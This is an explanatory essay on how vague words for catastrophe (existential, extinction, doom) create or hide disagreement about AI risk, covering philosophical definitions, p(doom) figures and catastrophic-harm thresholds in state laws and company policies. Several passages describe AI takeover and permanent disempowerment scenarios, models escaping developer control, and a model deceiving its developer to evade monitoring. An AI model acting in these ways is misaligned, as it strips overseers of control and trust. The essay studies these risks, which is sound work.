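# How Unclear Words for Catastrophe Affect Disagreement About AI Risk

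## What extinction, collapse and severe harm mean

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or some other disaster from which humanity never recovers. For years, mainly philosophers and a few computer scientists discussed this risk. Company heads, politicians and journalists now argue about it too, and they describe the feared outcome as "existential", "catastrophic", "extinction" or "doom". Together, these words cover outcomes from an accident that kills dozens of people to human extinction. People who use the same word for different outcomes may argue even though their views are compatible, or seem to agree when they mean different things. Finding out how often this happens requires evidence and some care about what the words can mean.

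An exchange from 2023 shows the difficulty. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had just left Google to warn about the technology. CNN (2023) asked whether he regretted not having done more to support Timnit Gebru, a researcher whom Google had forced out after she raised her own concerns. Hinton replied that such concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google employee, responded in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She found it stunning that anyone would deny that present harms to Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers are existential, and paraphrased Hinton's position as "Those aren't existential to me."

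Hinton was talking about the existence of humanity, while Whittaker was talking about the lives of people AI already harms, so both could be right. But they disagreed about more than wording, since Whittaker also regards an AI takeover as a fantasy that draws attention away from corporate power.

Six months later, Kamala Harris used both senses in one speech, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She first applied "existential" to AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons because they could endanger humanity's very existence. She then described a senior who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Even her first use is loose, because she spoke of bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions, and humanity would survive millions of deaths in a world of eight billion people.

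An older scheme accommodates all three speakers. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). People can recover from or cope with an endurable harm, whereas a terminal harm kills them or permanently cripples their lives. A stolen car is a personal, endurable harm, while a fatal car crash and a lifetime in prison are personal and terminal. Genocide is local and terminal. Bostrom used "existential" only for risks that are both global and terminal. Whittaker and Harris keep the idea of terminal harm but don't require it to be global.

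### The main terms

Human extinction is the death of every human being. In Bostrom's example of extinction by AI, a superintelligent machine receives a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Extinction has not happened if a small group survives, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could bring down civilization, states explicitly.

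Existential catastrophe is a wider term than extinction. Bostrom's definition covers outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord shortened this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction because an extinct species has no potential left. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify under both definitions, even though humanity would survive.

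An existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe, but "risk" is also ambiguous. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, lists four common meanings: an unwanted event, the cause of that event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the damage. Someone who calls AI "an existential risk" may mean that it could cause a disaster, without having any particular probability in mind.

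Global catastrophe means very large worldwide harm short of extinction. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be an example, which Bostrom classes as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. Usage varies, however, on whether catastrophe also includes extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order, as examples of catastrophic harm, and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. A forecast of "catastrophe" therefore includes extinction under that paper's usage, but not when a writer means only the lesser disasters.

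Civilizational collapse is the loss of large-scale social, economic and political order, whether or not people could rebuild it. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves describes a case in which a nuclear war or pandemic reduces humanity to a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced technological civilization never returns.

Permanent disempowerment means that humans lose control over the future and the means to regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that this need not start with a disaster. Governments and firms might hand one decision after another to AI systems until no election, court or strike could reverse the arrangement, even though everyone was still alive and perhaps living comfortably.

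Severe harm is much smaller than any of these, with dozens to thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in losses. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, and Bostrom lists it among the disasters that humanity has learned to manage by trial and error. But some AI laws call harm of about this size "catastrophic".

### Why "extinction" fails as a definition

Greaves starts from the simple definition of an existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species, and revises it to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. The extinction has to be premature because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy. The revised definition isn't limited to the human species because, if humans evolved into a different species or were replaced by other beings with comparable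 intelligence and capacity for welfare, the change need not be a loss from an impartial point of view. It also doesn't matter whether the survivors live on Earth.

That version is still too narrow, because analysts of these risks also worry about outcomes that leave survivors but seem about as bad as extinction. These include the subsistence world, permanent totalitarian rule, and extreme climate change that reduces the number of people the planet can support without making extinction come sooner. People also disagree about whether early extinction would be so bad. The case that it would be is fairly clear if you judge the world by the sum of everyone's welfare, but much less clear if you think an outcome is bad only when it is bad for particular people. Someone who doubts that extinction is so bad for this second reason may still want a word for permanent tyranny.

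Greaves therefore turns to definitions based on lost value. Under the first, an existential catastrophe is any event that actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Oddly, helping a stranger across the road would then count as an existential catastrophe if it changed, through a long chain of accidents, which people were later born, and one of them founded a permanent dictatorship a century later. Greaves does not regard this as fatal to the definition, since nobody could have known, but finds it more natural to use expected value, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability given the available evidence.

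The resulting test can be written as an inequality. Let E be the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) its expected value if the event C happened, and E(X) its expected value if humanity went extinct at once and without pain. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is some large fraction. The right-hand side uses immediate extinction as the measuring rod. Set the value after extinction at 0 and the expected value of the future at 100, and take α to be 0.9. A dictatorship seizes the world and has a 99% chance of lasting until humanity dies out. If a future under its rule is worth nothing and a future after its overthrow is worth the full 100, expected value falls to 1. The loss is 99, which exceeds 90, so the takeover counts even though escape remains possible. An event that cut expected value from 100 to 30 would fail the test at 0.9 and pass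 it at 0.5. Greaves considers both figures reasonable and sees no harm in the vagueness, because the concept itself is vague in the same way.

The phrase "if C happened" can be read in two ways. Suppose AI has already made a dictatorship permanent, but only the regime's inner circle knows. When the public finds out, expectations for the future fall sharply. If the test meant updating probabilities on the news, the discovery would itself count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers to ask what an event would cause. The discovery does nothing to entrench the dictatorship, so on this reading the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery is only evidence of it.

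Bostrom's and Ord's definitions depend on what "potential" means. If it means the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow would leave potential untouched, because hardly any future ever becomes strictly impossible. If it means the value to be expected if humanity acted as well as it could, tyrannies are ruled out by assumption. The remaining reading is expected value, so Greaves concludes that definitions based on potential and on expected value are equivalent once "potential" has a workable meaning. The definition she prefers also requires the loss to be permanent, to exclude enormous but brief suffering.

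This is the most careful treatment of the concept among these sources, but its definition is far from ordinary usage. Human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. Greaves allows that even a takeover by non-sentient AI that ended humanity might not qualify, if the AI went on to create great numbers of other beings with good lives. The definition also includes a value judgment, so two researchers could agree on everything that AI will do and still disagree about whether it amounts to an existential catastrophe.

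### Two proposals for plainer usage

Few participants in the public debate follow any such definition. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that people on both sides blur the terms. Among the critics, they cite Joy Buolamwini, whose book *Unmasking AI* moves between lethal weapons, deaths of individuals and structural violence without distinguishing them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. On the other side, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023 article, and Dan Hendrycks and co-authors use "catastrophic" and "existential" in an overview of catastrophic AI risks without saying how they differ. Swoboda and colleagues chose these few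 texts as illustrations. The examples show that the loose usage occurs in both camps, but not how common it is or whether it misled any reader.

Swoboda and colleagues propose the opposite remedy to Greaves's. They acknowledge the broader philosophical definition of "existential risk", which includes unrecoverable collapses and dystopias, but argue that the term should primarily mean the risk of human extinction because the current discussion of AI is mostly about extinction. Anyone can understand this definition and apply it without a theory of value. However, the argument relies on evidence about current usage, which they themselves describe as muddled. The proposal also leaves permanent tyranny and disempowerment without a collective name, although some people fear them as much as extinction.

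A third suggestion comes from research on climate change, where people have long argued over the label "existential threat". In *Existential Change*, SJ Beard and Kemp (2024) argue that the question "is climate change an existential risk?" can't be answered because the term "existential risk" is too vague and arbitrary. They object in particular to definitions based on humanity's "potential", which they think bring in either the author's own vision of a high-tech utopia or no clear idea at all. They propose returning to the everyday sense of the term, a risk to the existence of something, and requiring speakers to name what is at risk. A risk to the existence of humanity would then be called an extinction risk, and a risk to the existence of global industrial society a collapse risk.

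The rule would have helped in the 2023 exchange. Hinton would have had to say "humanity" and Whittaker "the people whom these systems already harm", which would have made clear that they still disagreed over whether a takeover is plausible and which danger deserves attention first. The rule works less well for outcomes in which nothing obvious ceases to exist. Under a permanent dictatorship, humanity survives, and industrial society may too. One could name "self-government" or "human control" as the lost object, but the argument would then depend mostly on that choice. Naming the object also leaves open whether the loss is permanent. If industrial society collapsed and returned three centuries later, Beard and Kemp would call that a collapse, but Ord probably would not call it an existential catastrophe.

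### Deaths, recovery and control

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes existential catastrophe as "a family of endpoints", namely extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. It rejects a single scale running from severe harm through global catastrophe to extinction, which works only if deaths are all that counts. The endpoints differ in the number of deaths, in whether humanity can recover, and in who is in charge afterwards. The hypothetical cases below vary all three.

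| Event | Deaths | Can humanity recover? | Who is in control afterwards? | Existential catastrophe in the broad sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen kills everyone | All | No | No one | Yes |
| A war kills half of humanity; civilization rebuilds | Billions | Yes | People | Probably not |
| A pandemic leaves a subsistence population that never rebuilds | Billions | No | People | Yes |
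| A world dictatorship becomes permanent | Possibly none | No | A small ruling group | Yes |
| AI systems keep all power for good; people live comfortably | Possibly none | No | AI systems | Disputed |
| An industrial accident kills thousands | Thousands | Yes | People | No |

The war ranks near the top by deaths, and the dictatorship may rank last, below the industrial accident. The dictatorship ranks above the war when the measure is whether humanity can recover. Both rankings are reasonable, because a person who cares most about people now alive has good reason to fear the war more, while a person who cares about all future generations may fear the dictatorship more. Only the pathogen is a clear case on the narrow usage that Swoboda and colleagues favor.

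Even scholars who accept a broad definition of existential catastrophe disagree about whether the comfortable world under AI control qualifies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts permanent disempowerment as existential by definition. Under Greaves's definition, the answer depends on how good the resulting future would be, and a world full of thriving people might lose too little expected value to qualify. The probability someone gives for an existential catastrophe from AI therefore depends partly on whether they count this case.

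### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Kasirzadeh also distinguishes two ways humanity could reach these outcomes. On the more familiar "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Ord similarly writes that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions, each survivable, build up and interact until societies are so fragile that an ordinary shock causes a collapse from which they cannot recover.

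Kasirzadeh illustrates the second route with a story set in 2040 that involves no superintelligence. By then, AI-made disinformation has wrecked public debate, household devices are open to attack, surveillance has worn down trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Because people no longer believe what they read, governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

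The accumulative hypothesis blurs the line Hinton drew on television between social and existential risks, and Kasirzadeh cites his remark as an example of the habit of keeping the two apart. If the hypothesis is right, manipulation and surveillance are existentially serious in a sense that neither Hinton nor Whittaker had in mind, because they could contribute to a final catastrophe. Kasirzadeh still defines existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable decline, and grants that not every social harm has existential implications. A wrongful arrest based on faulty facial recognition is not an existential catastrophe merely because it is part of a pattern that might lead to one.

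The gradual route is also less new than the contrast suggests. Bostrom's 2002 paper already had a category called "whimpers", in which an advanced civilization gradually but irrevocably loses the things we value. Kasirzadeh adds a mechanism built from harms that are already visible in some form. Its weak point is that civilizations have collapsed before without permanent losses for humanity as a whole. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But most of those economies recovered. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread widely, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, as it must be for the risk to count as existential. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that the model needs further validation and proposes simulating how AI-related disruptions interact.

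## How one unclear word can create or hide a disagreement

Philosophers call a dispute verbal when the two sides agree on the relevant facts and differ only over which words to use for them. In a well-known example from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel clings to the trunk and keeps moving, so that the tree is always between them. The dispute is over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means getting to its side and then behind it. Once both sides recognize the two meanings, they have nothing left to disagree about.

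David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute over a sentence verbal if the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. The word "wholly" distinguishes these from partly verbal disputes, in which people use a word differently and also disagree about the facts. Chalmers also describes verbal agreement, in which two people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently.

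On this account, a sentence alone doesn't determine whether a dispute over it is verbal or substantive. Two people could have a verbal dispute over "AI is an existential risk" while two others had a substantive one, so it makes little sense to call the whole debate about AI risk verbal.

### The elimination test

Many people can't give a good definition of words they use every day, so asking them to define their terms may not help. Chalmers proposes banning the contested word instead. The parties then look for a sentence without that word that they still disagree about and that expresses part of their original dispute. If they find one, the dispute wasn't wholly verbal, and if they can't, it probably was.

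Two people arguing over whether a defendant is a murderer can drop the word and still disagree about whether he used the knife. But if they are arguing over whether Pluto is a planet and already agree about its size and orbit, they will struggle to find anything left to disagree about without the word "planet". When the replacement sentence contains another unclear word, they drop that one too, since swapping "catastrophe" for "disaster" would not clarify the disagreement.

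Some public disagreements about AI clearly don't depend on wording. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said in 2024 that the idea of AI systems getting out of control and destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". She and Hinton would still disagree if they dropped the word "existential" and talked only about machines escaping control and people dying.

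Chalmers suggests numbering the senses of a term when people dispute what it really means. For example, existential risk₁ could be the risk of human extinction, and existential risk₂ the risk of losing humanity's long-term potential. Two researchers who disagree about the term can then give a probability for each. If their probabilities match and they agree on how bad the outcomes would be, they disagree only about which risk to call "existential risk".

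The test has an exception, which Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. Suppose two people agree on every fact about the comfortable world under AI control, and differ only over whether it would be a catastrophe. Without "catastrophe", they can argue over whether it would be "bad", and without "bad", over whether it would be "worth preventing". If every such word is banned, they can't state their disagreement, but they still disagree about values. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare and arise only for very basic concepts. They may be more common in arguments about AI, because "catastrophe" includes a judgment of value.

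Verbal disputes can also matter in practice. Chalmers points out that whether an act counts as "torture" may be a verbal question, yet the answer can change how a community treats the act. Similarly, if a law attaches duties to "catastrophic" risks, the word's meaning determines who has to obey. One can read part of Whittaker's complaint about Hinton as an argument over which harms deserve a word that draws attention.

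Critics can also be too quick to call a disagreement merely verbal. According to *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, anyone who says this of a philosophical debate takes on a heavy burden of proof, because the charge implies that careful people have been arguing about nothing. There is less reason to presume such care in television interviews and social media posts, but critics should still have to test whether a disagreement there is merely verbal.

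### A worked example

Suppose Anna and Ben hold the same beliefs about AI. Both think it has a 20% chance of causing an event this century that kills at least a million people, a 5% chance of causing one that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and a 1% chance of causing human extinction. A journalist asks them for the probability of an "AI catastrophe". Anna takes this to mean at least a million deaths and answers 20%, while Ben takes it to mean extinction and answers 1%. The journalist reports a twentyfold disagreement between experts. If the journalist asked about each death toll separately, Anna and Ben would give the same answers.

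Now suppose Clara and Dan both answer 10%, and the journalist reports a consensus. Clara means extinction, while Dan means at least a million deaths and puts extinction at only 0.1%, so their estimates of extinction differ by a factor of 100. They probably also disagree about the chance of at least a million deaths. Clara's estimate for that must be at least 10%, and might be 40%.

Many real disagreements are probably mixtures. Elena answers 30%, meaning a million deaths, and Frank answers 1%, meaning extinction. When the journalist asks both of them about both outcomes, Elena gives 3% for extinction and Frank gives 10% for a million deaths. The gap between their original answers splits into two factors:

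30% / 1% = (30% / 10%) × (10% / 1%) = 3 × 10

Elena's figure is three times Frank's on either question, so the factor of three is a real difference, while the factor of ten comes from the wording.

| Experts | Answers about "catastrophe" | At least a million deaths | Extinction | Apparent gap | Real gap on extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 20% and 1% | 20% and 20% | 1% and 1% | 20-fold | None |
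| Clara and Dan | 10% and 10% | 40% and 10% | 10% and 0.1% | None | 100-fold |
| Elena and Frank | 30% and 1% | 30% and 10% | 3% and 1% | 30-fold | 3-fold |

### p(doom) in practice

P(doom) is the probability a person gives for disaster from AI. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" generally includes human extinction, permanent disempowerment and civilizational collapse. Yet in *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a poll on an online forum, about 80% of respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. Only 21 people answered, too few to generalize from, but their answers show that people who follow the subject don't all share one definition.

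In a 2023 podcast interview, Paul Christiano, who once led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, put the chance of "doom" shortly after the arrival of human-level AI at up to about 50%, and the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die at 10–20%. The figures are compatible, because a takeover that kills most people is only one form of doom. But TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* had the 50% in its headline, while Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* used the 20%. A reader who saw both headlines might have thought that Christiano had changed his mind or that one outlet had misquoted him.

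*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) places Christiano at about 50% on a scale that runs from 0% to almost 100%. The computer scientist Yann LeCun is at the low end, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, is at the high end. Christiano would be much closer to LeCun if the scale used his takeover figure.

Differences in the assumed cause or date can have the same effect. *Against "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* gives a p(doom) of 2.6%, counting only cases where misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) kills or disempowers everyone. It gives about 8% for extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI. Someone with the same beliefs who counted both routes would report a figure about four times as high. A comment on *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes people who expect today's language models to stall and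 later systems to be hard to control. They could give a low probability of doom before 2030 and a high one before 2100.

These ambiguities can't explain the whole spread from 0% to almost 100%. Every common definition of doom includes extinction, so someone who gives 0% for doom also gives 0% for extinction, the outcome Yudkowsky predicts. Part of the disagreement may come from what people have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk.

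### How wording can misdirect priorities

With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, while a 20% chance of an event that kills a million people means 200,000. Extinction is a twentieth as likely in this example, but it accounts for 400 times as many expected deaths. An official who hears Anna's "20% chance of catastrophe" and pictures extinction will expect 1.6 billion deaths, about 20 times as many as Anna's beliefs imply. If the official pictures a million deaths instead, they will overlook nearly all of the expected deaths.

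These sums are crude because Anna's 20% was for *at least* a million deaths, so it already includes the larger disasters. If we split her estimates into bands that don't overlap, she gives 1% to extinction, 4% to events that kill at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone, and 15% to events that kill at least a million people but less than a tenth of humanity. Multiplying each probability by the lowest death toll in its band gives 80 million, 32 million and 150,000 expected deaths. The middle band, which neither Anna nor Ben had in mind, adds far more expected deaths than the lowest one.

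Expected deaths also leave out the future generations that extinction would prevent, and a permanent dictatorship that killed no one would count as zero. Nor do they show how much spending would reduce each risk. If a cheap safeguard would halve the chance of a million-death event, and no available measure would change the chance of extinction, the money would be better spent on the safeguard. The comparison also depends on a 1% estimate that no record of past extinctions can check. If the true figure were 0.01%, extinction would still account for 800,000 expected deaths, four times as many as the smaller event. At 0.001%, it would account for 80,000, less than half as many as the smaller event.

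### Why a narrower event cannot be more probable

If every case of event B is also a case of event A, then B can't be more probable than A:

P(B) ≤ P(A)

Human extinction involves more than a million deaths, so nobody can consistently consider it more likely than an event that kills at least a million people, for the same cause and period. This rule doesn't depend on any theory of AI, so it can reveal a problem in a set of answers even when nobody knows the true probabilities.

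The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that people easily break the rule that an event can't be more probable than a broader event that includes it. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about events in the following year. Half of the students estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The earthquake version received the higher average estimate, 3.1% against 2.2%, even though an earthquake is only one way such a flood could happen.

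Professional forecasters made the same mistake. Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting conference that summer. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland at 0.47%. The error appears in a wide range of populations, according to *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, which draws on hundreds of later studies.

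Tversky and Kahneman argued that a plausible cause makes an outcome easier to imagine, and that people mistake that ease for likelihood. Each participant saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. More charitably, a forecaster who hadn't thought of Poland might have learned something from the question and reasonably raised the estimate. Even so, the two groups' averages can't both be right, and anyone who had asked only one of the questions wouldn't have known that its wording had shaped the estimate.

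The format of a question can reduce the error. In another experiment, students estimated the percentage of men in a health survey who had had a heart attack, and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher estimate for the narrower group. The error rate dropped to 25% when students estimated how many of 100 men fell into each group, and to 11% when they also estimated how many were over 55. This suggests asking the same people about extinction and smaller disasters side by side, preferably as a number of cases out of 100 or 1,000.

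Some answers in surveys of AI researchers break the rule. The respondents may have been confused or influenced by the framing of the question, but they may also have understood the words in a way that makes the events separate. Someone who uses "catastrophe" only for disasters that humanity survives can consistently give 2% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction. Under Greaves's definition, extinction isn't always an "existential catastrophe" either. Answers that break the rule are inconsistent only if the respondent took the narrower event to be part of the wider one. Nor can we conclude that people understand the words in the same way because their answers follow the rule, since Clara and Dan both followed it but understood the words differently.

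### Retreating to a weaker claim

People can also change the sense of a word during an argument. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel called one form of this a "motte and bailey", after a type of medieval castle in which a stone tower on a mound (the motte) protected the pleasant but poorly defended land around it (the bailey). The speaker makes a bold claim, defends only a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold claim once the challenge is over. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped popularize the term, gives the example "reality is socially constructed" in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014). This is uncontroversial if it means only that people see the world through the categories of their society.

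*Levels of Doom*, a forum post, describes how people who fear AI can switch between claims about extinction and disempowerment. A speaker whose main worry is extinction argues instead about "existential risk", which includes disempowerment. If a critic asks why AI systems would kill everyone, the speaker can fall back on the claim that humans would lose control, which is easier to support but doesn't justify then saying that everyone will die. According to the post, though, many of Yudkowsky's arguments for extinction work equally well as arguments for disempowerment. Changing the claim is therefore legitimate if the speaker admits it and stops drawing conclusions about extinction.

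People who think the risk is low can make the same move, as the title of *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* suggests. A speaker claims that existential risk from AI is low. A critic replies that Bostrom's definition includes a future in which AI systems permanently control nearly all resources and humans keep a small, comfortable share. The speaker then defends only the claim that "doom" is unlikely, arguing that such a future wouldn't be doom. That may be true, but it doesn't show that existential risk in Bostrom's sense is low.

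A related complaint concerns *AI as Normal Technology*, an article that opposes the focus on superintelligence. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* objects that one of the article's co-authors, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, foresees company heads being able to hand most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. Readers may take "normal" to mean much smaller changes. This would be a motte and bailey only if someone used the label to suggest small changes and then defended only the more modest view that AI will resemble earlier technologies in certain respects.

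It is easy to accuse someone of switching between a bold claim and a modest one, but the accusation is often unfair because the claims may come from different people. One way to check is to grant the modest claim and see whether the speaker is satisfied. That should be enough for someone who only wants agreement that AI could be dangerous, but someone who wants a worldwide ban needs a stronger premise.

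*Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* discusses this worry in the case of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote. Readers may suspect that if they accept the book's central claim, they will be counted as supporters of policies they never agreed to. The post calls this concern reasonable and recommends that campaigns state their further demands openly. It credits Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with usually doing so, including about its position that governments should be willing to go to war over illegal data centers.

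### The case for vague words

Vague language can help people cooperate. Someone who fears AI-designed pathogens and someone who fears an AI takeover may both support independent safety tests without first agreeing on what "catastrophic risk" means. A commenter on *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* goes further and defends a mild motte and bailey as a way to build a broad coalition. In the commenter's example, a television broadcast would pair the message that many trusted people oppose building superintelligence with the message that a rogue superintelligence might kill everyone, usually without explaining that some of those people don't share that fear. The commenter would still rule out falsely claiming that they do.

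This is a deliberate use of verbal agreement, in Chalmers's sense. It does little harm while the members of a coalition want the same measure, but it causes trouble when they have to choose between measures. The person who fears pathogens may want most of the money to go to screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would do little to prevent the takeover that the other person fears. The broadcast may also lead viewers to overestimate how many experts expect extinction.

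Broad words are also useful because nobody can list every way AI might cause a disaster. Tversky and Kahneman point out that each detail added to a story can make it more convincing, although it can only make the story less probable. They also warn that people who reason from scenarios favor outcomes reached through a chain of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that could happen in many unlikely ways. A forecaster who considers only a detailed takeover story may therefore give it too much weight and neglect the other ways AI could cause a disaster.

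However, a term broad enough to cover unknown routes to catastrophe can still be precise. "AI causes the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2100" specifies the result without specifying the route, an approach used in forecasting studies that define outcomes in advance. Permanent disempowerment is harder to define this way, because any exact threshold for how much of government, industry and the armed forces AI systems must run before humans have lost control would be partly arbitrary. A vague word may therefore describe the fear more accurately than a number would, but two people who attach percentages to that word may be estimating different things.

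## How laws and company policies define catastrophic harm

A company can't comply with a law on "catastrophic risk" unless it knows which risks the law covers, so legislators have had to set numerical thresholds. California's thresholds matter most because New York and Illinois copied them. California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

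### The state laws

The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a company's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property losses. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

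This definition covers some events that few people would call catastrophes. Fifty-one serious injuries are enough, even if everyone survives. An unsupervised AI system stealing $1.1 billion from a bank would also qualify, even if no one were hurt. But some deadlier events fall outside the definition. If a model misread a sensor and crashed an airliner, killing 200 people, that probably wouldn't count, because the model would not have helped with a weapon, escaped control or done anything that would be one of the listed crimes if a human had done it.

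SB 53's definition has no upper limit, so the release of an AI-designed virus that killed everyone would count too. But its requirement of a single incident leaves out much of what philosophers worry about. Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, an existential catastrophe need not result from any single incident, and gradual disempowerment might involve no incident at all. SB 53's definition and "existential catastrophe" therefore differ in more than severity, since each covers cases that the other leaves out.

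The law also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", some of which are much smaller. If a developer loses control of a model and one person is injured, it must tell the state within 15 days. Even if nobody is hurt, it must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

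Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to rewrite New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act using California's law as the base, City & State New York (2025) reported. She signed the act on December 19, 2025 and the amendments on March 27, 2026, with enforcement to begin on January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two thresholds and list of acts as California's law. It also specifies that a fall in the value of shares is not a property loss, so an incident that cut a company's market value by billions wouldn't meet either threshold for that reason alone.

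Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Its bill text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same figures, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the enacted definition "virtually identical" to the other two states' definitions.

Legislators could easily have chosen a different casualty threshold. In the summer of 2025, a California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 gave the threshold as more than 100 people, and by September another Assembly analysis gave it as more than 50. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill, uses the term "critical harm" and starts at 100 people. Because the number marks the point at which a company's duties begin, the change in California probably doesn't mean that legislators had revised their idea of a catastrophe.

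### Federal and European definitions

Congress separated the terms more carefully in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which covers all large disasters, not only AI. In the U.S. Code, "existential risk" means "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", which is close to the narrow usage that Swoboda and colleagues recommend. "Global catastrophic risk" means the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". This definition does not specify a number of deaths.

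The act combines the two in a third term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", which is broader than either because it includes threats that may cause the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure. Read literally, this definition could cover an attack on one country's power grid, which would neither kill everyone nor set back civilization worldwide.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the term "systemic risk", which it defines by the effects that powerful general-purpose models could have on matters such as public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of victims. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with both California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for these models, shows how the two laws differ in practice. It lists four kinds of systemic risk. Three of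 them (cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons) resemble the acts listed in SB 53. The fourth, harmful manipulation, includes election interference and other campaigns that could undermine democracy without injuring anyone.

### Company policies

AI companies also have voluntary safety policies, which generally address larger harms than the state laws do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. That level describes a model's ability to find and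 exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, not the number of people who would be harmed.

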